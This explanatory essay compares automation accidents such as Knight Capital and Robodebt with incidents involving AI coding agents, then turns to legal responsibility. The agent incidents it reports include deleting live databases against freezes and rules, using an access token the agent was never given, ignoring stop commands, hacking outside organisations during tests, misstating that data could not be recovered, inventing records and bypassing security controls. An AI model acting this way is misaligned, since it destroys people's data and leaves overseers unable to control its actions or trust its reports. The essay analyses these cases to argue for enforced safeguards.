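The futures' prices fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Thirteen minutes after the program started, an automatic circuit breaker paused trading in them for five seconds, and their prices began to recover. By then, the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' automated systems paused because they couldn't distinguish prices that reflected real news from faulty data. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier values, some at a penny a share. The exchanges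 later cancelled these trades.

Each program's owner presumably knew its rule, but no owner could see how the rules would combine. Traders saw prices collapsing without knowing why. They could switch their programs off, and many did, but this removed buyers from the market and made prices fall further.

The cause is still in dispute. CME Group, which ran the futures market, defended the fund manager's orders as legitimate, noting that they made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. That isn't a strong defence, because the program was built to sell 9% of the volume, and the volume was inflated. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, who had the complete trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. On this reading, their programs contributed to the crash without malfunctioning, because they behaved as usual under extraordinary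 selling pressure.

In 2015, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the Flash Crash. They said he placed large orders that he planned to cancel, including on the day of the crash, to push prices down. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. It is uncertain how much his orders contributed to the fall. If they contributed a great deal, the crash was partly a result of misuse, though Sarao is very unlikely to have intended the collapse.

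### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule simple enough to check on paper. It was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits because they hadn't reported all their earnings. The tax office knew roughly what each person had earned from an employer over a year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the period and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

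The rule fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student is on a café's books for a whole year but works only in the first half, earning $2,000 a fortnight. She then claims benefits for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Averaging her $26,000 gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, an invented but realistic rate, the calculation is

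13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850

She owes nothing, but the scheme would demand $5,850.

Officials had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt. A compliance officer investigated mismatches, could ask the employer for pay records, and used averaging only in limited circumstances. Under Robodebt, recipients of the letter had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system could apply the average without an officer checking it. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

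The royal commission into the scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that such averaging wasn't consistent with the law. Officials later received complaints and tribunal decisions against the practice, but the scheme continued for years, until the government conceded a court case in November 2019. In the class action that followed, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The commission also heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

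Robodebt doesn't fit the definition of an accident well. The government intended to raise the debts, and some officials knew that averaging could be wrong and was probably unlawful. Most of them don't seem to have aimed to collect money that people didn't owe, but the longer they ignored the warnings, the harder it became to call the harm unintended. The scheme belongs in this comparison because errors that officers used to correct became routine once they stopped checking each case.

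### Unknown functions and missing checks

| Case | Was the function unknown? | Had human review been removed? | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Yes: staff didn't know Power Peg was still active or couldn't stop | Yes: nobody approved individual orders, though staff could watch the total | 45 minutes, after an hour and a half of unread e-mails |
| 737 MAX | Unknown to the Lion Air pilots, but known to Boeing | Partly: MCAS needed no approval, but pilots could oppose it or cut the power | 13 minutes and 6 minutes |
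| Flash Crash | Owners knew their own programs but not the combined effect | Yes: programs placed orders without approval | 13 minutes, with the steepest fall in the last four and a half |
| Robodebt | No: officials knew the rule | Yes, in cases where the system applied the average by itself | More than four years |

Robodebt is clear evidence that removing human review can cause serious harm even when everyone in charge can understand the function. The 737 MAX is close to the opposite case, because two trained pilots could intervene, but on the Lion Air flight they didn't know what was pushing the nose down. Three Mile Island is a clearer example, because its operators were running the plant themselves and misunderstood an indicator light.

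The two problems are worse together because they use up different parts of the same limited time:

time left to act = time until serious harm − time to notice − time to diagnose

People take longer to notice a problem when they no longer review individual decisions, and longer to diagnose it when they don't know about the function causing it. At Knight, a person reviewing individual orders could have seen almost immediately that one customer's order was producing thousands of trades. Someone who knew that Power Peg was still on the eighth server could have understood the e-mails and disconnected that server before the market opened. Knight had neither safeguard. If its losses had built up evenly, stopping the trades after 15 minutes would have saved about $300 million.

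The times in the table don't prove this by themselves, because the processes ran at very different speeds. An aircraft near the ground leaves little time even when only one of the problems is present, while a benefits agency that sends letters leaves plenty. The four cases were also chosen because they went badly, so they can't show how often either problem leads to harm. Many companies, for example, presumably have disused code that never runs.

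Finding the cause of a malfunction matters less when people can stop the system safely. Knight didn't need to find Power Peg to disconnect SMARS, and a five-second trading pause halted the fall in futures prices before anyone had explained the fall. The Lion Air pilots couldn't pause the flight, but they could have cut power to the stabiliser without knowing about MCAS, as the previous crew did.

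### What carries over to AI agents

The organisational lessons don't depend on how the software works. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies one of them to Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which DeepMind argued that an AI system with harmful goals would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm under normal oversight. The reviewers cited two counterexamples, Knight Capital and the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In both cases, an ordinary change passed through a trusted route and the usual controls failed to stop it. An AI agent with permission to install software could cause the same kind of damage by mistake, without hiding anything. The examples show that such damage is possible, but not how often agents would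 cause it.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI isn't novel enough to need a new theory of safety. They say developers who treat a good score on a safety test as proof that a product is safe are like engineers who test each component but not the whole system. The Flash Crash supports their argument, since testing each trading program alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

The shop's team could also make a mistake similar to Knight's failed repair. If the agent misbehaves after an update, the team may restore the previous model. But if the team has given the agent new tools and permissions in the meantime, the old model will be working in conditions nobody has tested it in, and the system may not be as safe as it was before.

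A fault is much harder to fix in a trained model. Investigators could read Knight's code and find the misplaced counter that kept Power Peg from stopping. Boeing could rewrite MCAS, and the FAA could test the result. A trained model has no faulty line of code to delete, and retraining it to remove one behaviour may change others. Its output is also partly random, so investigators who repeat the conditions of an accident may not see the same behaviour.

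This contrast has limits. The rules behind the Flash Crash were ordinary code, and investigators had detailed trading records, but they still disagree about what caused it. And much of the software around an AI agent is as readable as Knight's. The shop's team could have looked up what its access key permitted without understanding the model.

Robodebt's rule was readable, so once the people it harmed knew about the averaging, they could show with a few payslips why it was wrong, and lawyers could argue that no law allowed it. A trained model might have estimated fortnightly earnings more accurately and produced fewer false debts, but a person with a false debt would have found it much harder to show where the calculation went wrong.

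## What accidents have AI agents caused so far?

The best-documented accidents involve coding agents that deleted live data or took a service offline. The victims of the two best-known deletions got their data back. In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing also broke into other organisations' systems. These cases don't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong and some accidents never become public.

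### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr, used it to build an app around a database of company contacts. According to SaaStr, the agent could change the code and the live database. On the ninth day, after some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles.

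Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it. He also hadn't realised that the test version of his app used the same database as the live one. All Replit apps worked this way at the time, so any mistake during testing could destroy real data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack (2025) points out that Replit described this function in its quick-start guide and stated that it covered database changes. Lemkin had relied on the agent both to do the work and to tell him how to repair the damage, and he nearly gave up on data that he could restore.

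Accounts differ on whether the agent tried to hide the deletion. SaaStr claims it did. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds that the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover up the deletion. The Register lists the invented users as a separate error, and Lemkin was already complaining about fake data before he reported the deletion. Most of the evidence comes from his posts and from messages the agent wrote when he questioned it, which are weak evidence of why it acted.

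Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for testing and live use, and a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Lemkin welcomed both but doubted they would enforce a freeze.

### Amazon, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. According to GeekWire's summary of the account given by the newspaper's four sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, adds from the same reporting that the agent had an operator's permissions and that the engineers hadn't asked a second person to approve the changes, as they normally would. Employees also said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers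 to use AI for coding at least once a week.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than usual.

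These accounts are compatible. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose the deletion, and the newspaper's sources also blamed the permissions and the missing approval. Amazon is right that people cause such outages too. In 2017 one of its engineers mistyped a command and disrupted its main storage service in Virginia for about four hours. But excessive permissions explain only why Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it treated deletion as a suitable repair. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which restores the check that the engineers reportedly skipped.

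According to The Decoder, Amazon employees described another outage involving an AI assistant called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Another dispute followed in March, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of them involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This was a failure of human oversight but not a case of full delegation, because the engineer still made the decision.

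### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in the access credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

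To do this, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions anywhere in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew this. The accident closely resembles the online shop's loss of its backups, except that the shop's team gave its agent the key, while PocketOS had only left the token where the agent could find it. An agent can therefore use the authority of any credential it can reach, whether or not anyone meant to delegate it.

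The rules for the agent prohibited destructive commands unless a user requested one, but nothing enforced them. Railway had a 48-hour delay in which people could undo a deletion. Writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the delay covered deletions on Railway's website but not the direct request that the agent sent. Railway has since extended the delay to direct requests.

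The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

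Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access. PocketOS apparently didn't know that Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters, and for more than 30 hours even Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

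Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, where it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That fits the known facts, but a model asked to explain an action can give a plausible cause whether or not it is the real one.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident while using Claude Code to update a website. Fortune (2026) reports that a small mistake in setting up his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were live. It then deleted the real site, including a database with years of course data, when it should have removed only duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

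### Agents that AI laboratories were testing

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI later paused part of its training.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Its models had breached real organisations during hacking tests that Anthropic had misconfigured.

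### Were these accidents?

Nobody seems to have intended the harm in any of these cases. The cases differ in how clearly someone had prohibited what the agent did, and in whether the agent had the information it needed to comply.

The Amazon case is the most ordinary, since Kiro had permission to make changes and no published account mentions an instruction not to delete the environment. Grigorev's agent had wrong information about which systems were live, and correcting it would probably have prevented the deletion.

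The PocketOS incident is harder to classify. If the agent believed the volume was part of the staging environment, it made a factual mistake. But it also used a token that nobody had given it for the task, and it had been told not to take destructive actions unless asked. The prohibition at Replit was even clearer. The agent there may have lost track of it during a long session, or it may have given more weight to completing the work than to obeying it. It isn't possible to tell which from the published messages.

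The Hugging Face incident may come closest to an agent pursuing a goal against its operators, since the agents attacked a company outside the test. If they did so to improve their score, they resemble the boat that circled for points without finishing the race, except that they harmed an outsider. But the test called for hacking, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about what an agent would do while repairing an online shop.

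The misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests let the models reach real organisations. The incidents were accidents caused by the set-up if the models mistook those organisations for part of the exercise, but the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the models' actions if they carried on despite clear signs that the targets were real.

Better information helps an agent that has made a mistake, but it does little to stop one that understands a limit and disregards it. A block that the agent can't bypass works in both cases, and neither Lemkin nor Crane had one.

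### Authorised tasks and harmful sequences

Huang argues that these accidents have a common structure. People authorise a task in ordinary language, while software checks single operations, such as running a command or opening a file. The harm arises at a third level, from the combined effect of these operations. A record might list 47 approvals without showing the result they were leading to.

The online shop shows how this could happen. Suppose that its agent may raise a price by up to 2% without approval, and it raises the same price by 1% on 47 occasions. Each change passes the check, but together they multiply the price by

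1.01^47 ≈ 1.60

Customers now pay 60% more, though nobody authorised the increase. A limit on the total change in a week would catch this, but a check on each change never would.

Most of the real cases fit only part of Huang's argument.

| Case | What people had authorised | Could a check on one operation have prevented the harm? | Did the harm build up over a sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Building an app, then no changes during the freeze | Yes, by blocking deletions in the live database | Hardly |
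| Amazon | Changes to resolve a problem | Probably, if a second person had reviewed the deletion | Unclear |
| PocketOS | A routine task in staging | Yes, by delaying or refusing one request | Partly: the agent first searched for a token |
| Grigorev | Updating a website | Only if the checker knew which systems were live | Hardly |
| Hugging Face | Hacking within a test | Probably, if the test had blocked access to outside systems | Unclear |
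| Anthropic's tests | Hacking within a test | Probably, if the tests had blocked access to real organisations | Unclear |

In every case, the harmful action was outside the authorised task. Lemkin asked for an app and Crane's agent was working on a staging problem, and neither man asked for a deletion. But at Replit and PocketOS, the decisive operation was dangerous by itself and nothing checked it, so Huang's claim that no single step looked alarming is wrong for these two cases. They are better evidence for checking single operations than for giving up on such checks.

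Another of Huang's examples fits better. A Meta researcher named Yue let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email, and told it to suggest deletions but not act until she agreed. The agent lost this instruction from its memory and began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she shut the process down herself. Losing one email rarely matters, so most of the harm came from the number of deletions. Even here, a check that enforced her instruction would have prevented the first deletion.

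Huang also describes a Google DeepMind proposal to assign a task only if software can verify its outcome. That would rule out a lot of useful work, since few people can specify a finished app in advance. For Lemkin and Crane, it would have been enough to specify that the live data had to survive.

### What users report

Most failures of delegation are much less dramatic. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looks at cases in which an agent carried out delegated work in a way its user didn't expect, excluding those where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. The researchers used a language model to find and classify these failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers divided the failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

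| Group | Examples | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Running on without progress, wasting money, stopping early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignoring an instruction, departing from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reporting work it never did, misstating what tools it has | 17.3% |
| Limits of autonomy | Acting outside the task, not asking before a serious step | 15.7% |
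| Social norms | Flattery, unjustified confidence | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Revealing private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

The failures most like the accidents above are a small part of the total. Taking a consequential step without asking made up 4.2%, and bypassing a security control made up 1.3%. These are shares of what people chose to post, mainly in coding forums, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. The classifier was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of those that human readers identified.

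The researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. They then read short scenarios, and each category of failure had happened to at least one person. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. Neither the failures people recalled unprompted nor the Reddit counts matched how common the failures were in the survey. An organisation that only asks its staff what has gone wrong will probably get an incomplete list.

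The participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61 across 23 categories). Five of the 17 people asked (29%) had seen an agent bypass a security control. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13% to 53%. Others may also have had an agent do this without noticing.

Survey respondents who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who hadn't, and were more willing to delegate again. This could help explain why people keep delegating after things go wrong. But the failures they experienced may have been mild, and people who suffered a disaster may have stopped using agents and so never taken the survey.

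The remedies they proposed are more worrying. The most common, at 36%, was to change the agent's instructions. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Lemkin and Crane had both relied on instructions, and permissions would have protected them better.

### What incident lists can't show

Public lists of incidents are useful for finding out what can go wrong. They are a poor basis for estimating how likely it is. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, for example, records the PocketOS deletion from published reports, so a similar deletion that nobody wrote about would be missing. To turn a list into a failure rate, researchers would need to know

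failure rate = *k* / (*r* × *n*)

where *k* is the number of accidents on the list, *r* is the share of accidents that reach it and *n* is the number of runs. Suppose that a list contains ten accidents. If half of all accidents reach the list and agents have completed 100 million runs, the rate is one in five million. If only 1% reach it and there have been a million runs, the rate is one in 1,000. The same ten accidents are consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 5,000.

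Lists of accidents probably miss most minor ones. The Replit and PocketOS cases became public because the customers posted about them. Amazon's outage prompted no customer enquiries, and the public learned of it only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Companies have a reason to keep such events quiet, and some may not know that an agent was involved. Outsiders can't rely on developers' test results instead. According to Huang, the AI Agent Index from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found no published internal safety evaluations for 25 of 30 leading agents.

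Incident lists also don't compare agents with people doing the same work. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from the live database while trying to fix a fault. Several backup methods turned out not to work, and customers lost about six hours of data. A list of AI incidents would include this mistake only if an agent had made it.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools than without them. That could be true, but outsiders can't check it unless Amazon publishes how many changes people and agents each made, how risky those changes were and how many went wrong. Even then, the comparison could mislead if engineers gave agents the easier jobs, or the ones they didn't have time to check.

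## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

When an AI system makes a harmful decision, courts can usually hold the organisation that deployed it responsible. Finding a person who deserves the blame is much harder. Sometimes nobody does, and sometimes most of the blame falls on whoever was supposed to be monitoring the system, even if others had more control. European law requires human review of some decisions, but review doesn't help much if the reviewer can't tell when the system is wrong.

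### The responsibility gap

Weizenbaum worried in 1972 that responsibility disappears when computers decide. Matthias made a more precise argument, based on control, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He held that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. This usually settles who is responsible for an accident with an ordinary product. If someone burns her house down while using a candle normally, she is responsible, because she knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

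Matthias then imagined a Mars rover that photographs the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and called this a responsibility gap. He expected the gap to widen, because people wouldn't give up such machines, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes.

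His argument only partly fits today's AI agents. The rover keeps learning as it works, while the weights of the model inside a coding agent usually stay fixed between updates. But the agent's developers still can't predict each decision it makes.

Not knowing is also a poor excuse for someone who could easily have found out. When the online shop lost its backups, nobody knew that the access key permitted deletion, but anyone on the team could have checked, so that part of the accident leaves no responsibility gap. A gap is more plausible for the model's judgement that the volumes were unused, because reasonable testing might not have shown that it would make that judgement.

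### Ways to close the gap

One reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the system. That person may not foresee a particular mistake, but she can foresee that there will be some and limit the damage. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote. He says the maker of a self-learning lift isn't responsible when it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, but might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning.

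*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's system, and no person had directed them individually. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects that saying the model "went rogue" distracts from those choices.

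Gradual delegation makes this reply harder to apply, because there may be no single decision to deploy the system. At the shop, a former colleague created the key, a programmer dropped the approvals and a supplier trained the model. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty in computing as the problem of many hands.

The obvious response is to share the responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an arrangement in which several people are responsible at different stages of a system's life, and others can trace what each of them did. For example, a log would record both an operator's approval of an action and what she could see when she gave it. Traceability matters because people who share a vague responsibility may each leave the work to someone else. If one named person at the shop had to approve every access key, she would have to answer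 for each approval, whatever the others did.

A third option is strict liability, under which an organisation pays for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends moving towards it so that firms can't use an agent's autonomy as a shield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop could spend $2,000 a year on a safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss to its customers from 5% to 1%. The expected harm would fall by

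(0.05 − 0.01) × $100,000 = $4,000 a year

So the safeguard is worth buying. Strict liability gives the shop a reason to buy it, because the shop would have to pay for the loss whether or not it had been careless. If customers had to prove carelessness instead, the shop might expect to escape payment, since nobody can fully explain why the agent acted as it did. But a shop with only $30,000 and no insurance can't pay more than that, so the safeguard saves it just $1,200 a year and taking the risk is cheaper. Strict liability may therefore need compulsory insurance to work.

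Strict liability could also lead a firm to keep using people for work that an agent would do more safely, because the firm would pay for every mistake an agent makes but only for careless mistakes by employees. And it settles only who pays. That may be enough for a lost database, but a bereaved family may also want to know who did wrong.

Revised EU product liability rules, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, extend strict liability for defective products to software. But victims normally still have to show that the product was defective. The rules also exclude data used for professional purposes, so the online shop couldn't use them to claim for its backups.

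### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which she had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the control room gave operators misleading information. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over.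 An accident caused by a badly designed handover looks like pilot error because the rules don't cover any other kind of fault.

Elish expects operators to take the blame when an accident attracts immediate publicity and they appear to have been in control. She doesn't claim that this happens after every accident. The technicians who operated the Therac-25, for example, could only tell that it had given an overdose when patients felt pain. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of investigation had already placed the fault with the manufacturer.

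A requirement for human approval can make it look as if a person made the decision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that such requirements expose supervisors to legal claims, even though supervisors have little chance to review each decision when agents make hundreds in succession. If the shop's programmer had approved the deletion of the backups as her 180th request of the day, the log would have shown only that she approved it.

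### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

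The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever it changed the classification, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and to leave real emergencies to the operator. After that second, the system could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

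Uber had also weakened other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, though Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for more than 26 seconds. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, while the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

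The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, so "probable cause" isn't a finding of guilt.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the backup driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020 (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). She later pleaded guilty to endangerment (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

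| | What they controlled | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watching the road and taking over | Pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | The braking design, the number of operators and their supervision | Settled with the family and lost permission to test in Arizona, but faced no criminal charges |
| Arizona | The rules for testing on public roads | Received safety recommendations from the NTSB |

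Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly, because she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it. She also broke Uber's rule against using phones, and the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". The stronger complaint is that only she faced prosecution, even though Uber had removed safeguards that didn't depend on her attention.

Uber could have foreseen both dangers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of monitoring automation, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching. The crash isn't a good example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because several people had enough knowledge and control to prevent it. Prosecutors may have had sound legal reasons for not charging Uber, but the operator, who had the least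 power over the design, still received the heaviest personal penalty.

### What European law requires of reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human review and contest the decision. Regulators don't accept a token review, as the World Economic Forum notes. The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

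A company could try to avoid these duties by saying somebody else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it disclosed only the general method and argued that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

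According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan. The ruling means that a company can't count on escaping Article 22 just because an employee signs off on the result. But it leaves national courts to decide how heavily a decision must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply, and a lender that overrules one score in five might be treated differently.

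The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

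The classification depends on what a system is for, not on how much it can do by itself. An agent that maintains an online shop would usually fall outside it, even if the agent had permission to delete every customer record.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require, which fits the later experiment in which testers missed most of the dangerous commands. He also found that, as a result, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, reassure the public that a person reviews every case, and blame that person when something goes wrong. In Elish's terms, the agency has set up a moral crumple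 zone before any accident happens.

Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and reject them. An agency could test the oversight by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

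Green's argument is strongest against using human review as an excuse to deploy a system that isn't good enough. It doesn't show that review is worthless, and Robodebt did more damage after officers stopped checking its debts. His remedy also relies on democratic approval. Most private companies have no equivalent, so a software firm can run an AI agent on its own systems without asking anyone.

### Companies held to their systems' decisions

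Courts have made companies answer for their software without having to solve the responsibility gap. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused his claim because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him and that he could have found the correct policy on another page of its website.

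The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part more than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so this wasn't strict liability. The case was a small claim, and its outcome doesn't bind other courts.

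An American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns whether the software's supplier can also be responsible. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that it discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge let him pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' legal agent, meaning a party acting on their behalf. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to its software the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

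Neither case involved an AI agent that acts through tools. The reasoning in *Moffatt* would probably still apply if the shop's agent promised a customer a refund. An accident like the one at PocketOS is more complicated, because a court would have to divide the loss among the company that used the agent, the suppliers of the agent and its model, and the hosting provider that accepted the deletion request.

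### Can an AI system be held to account?

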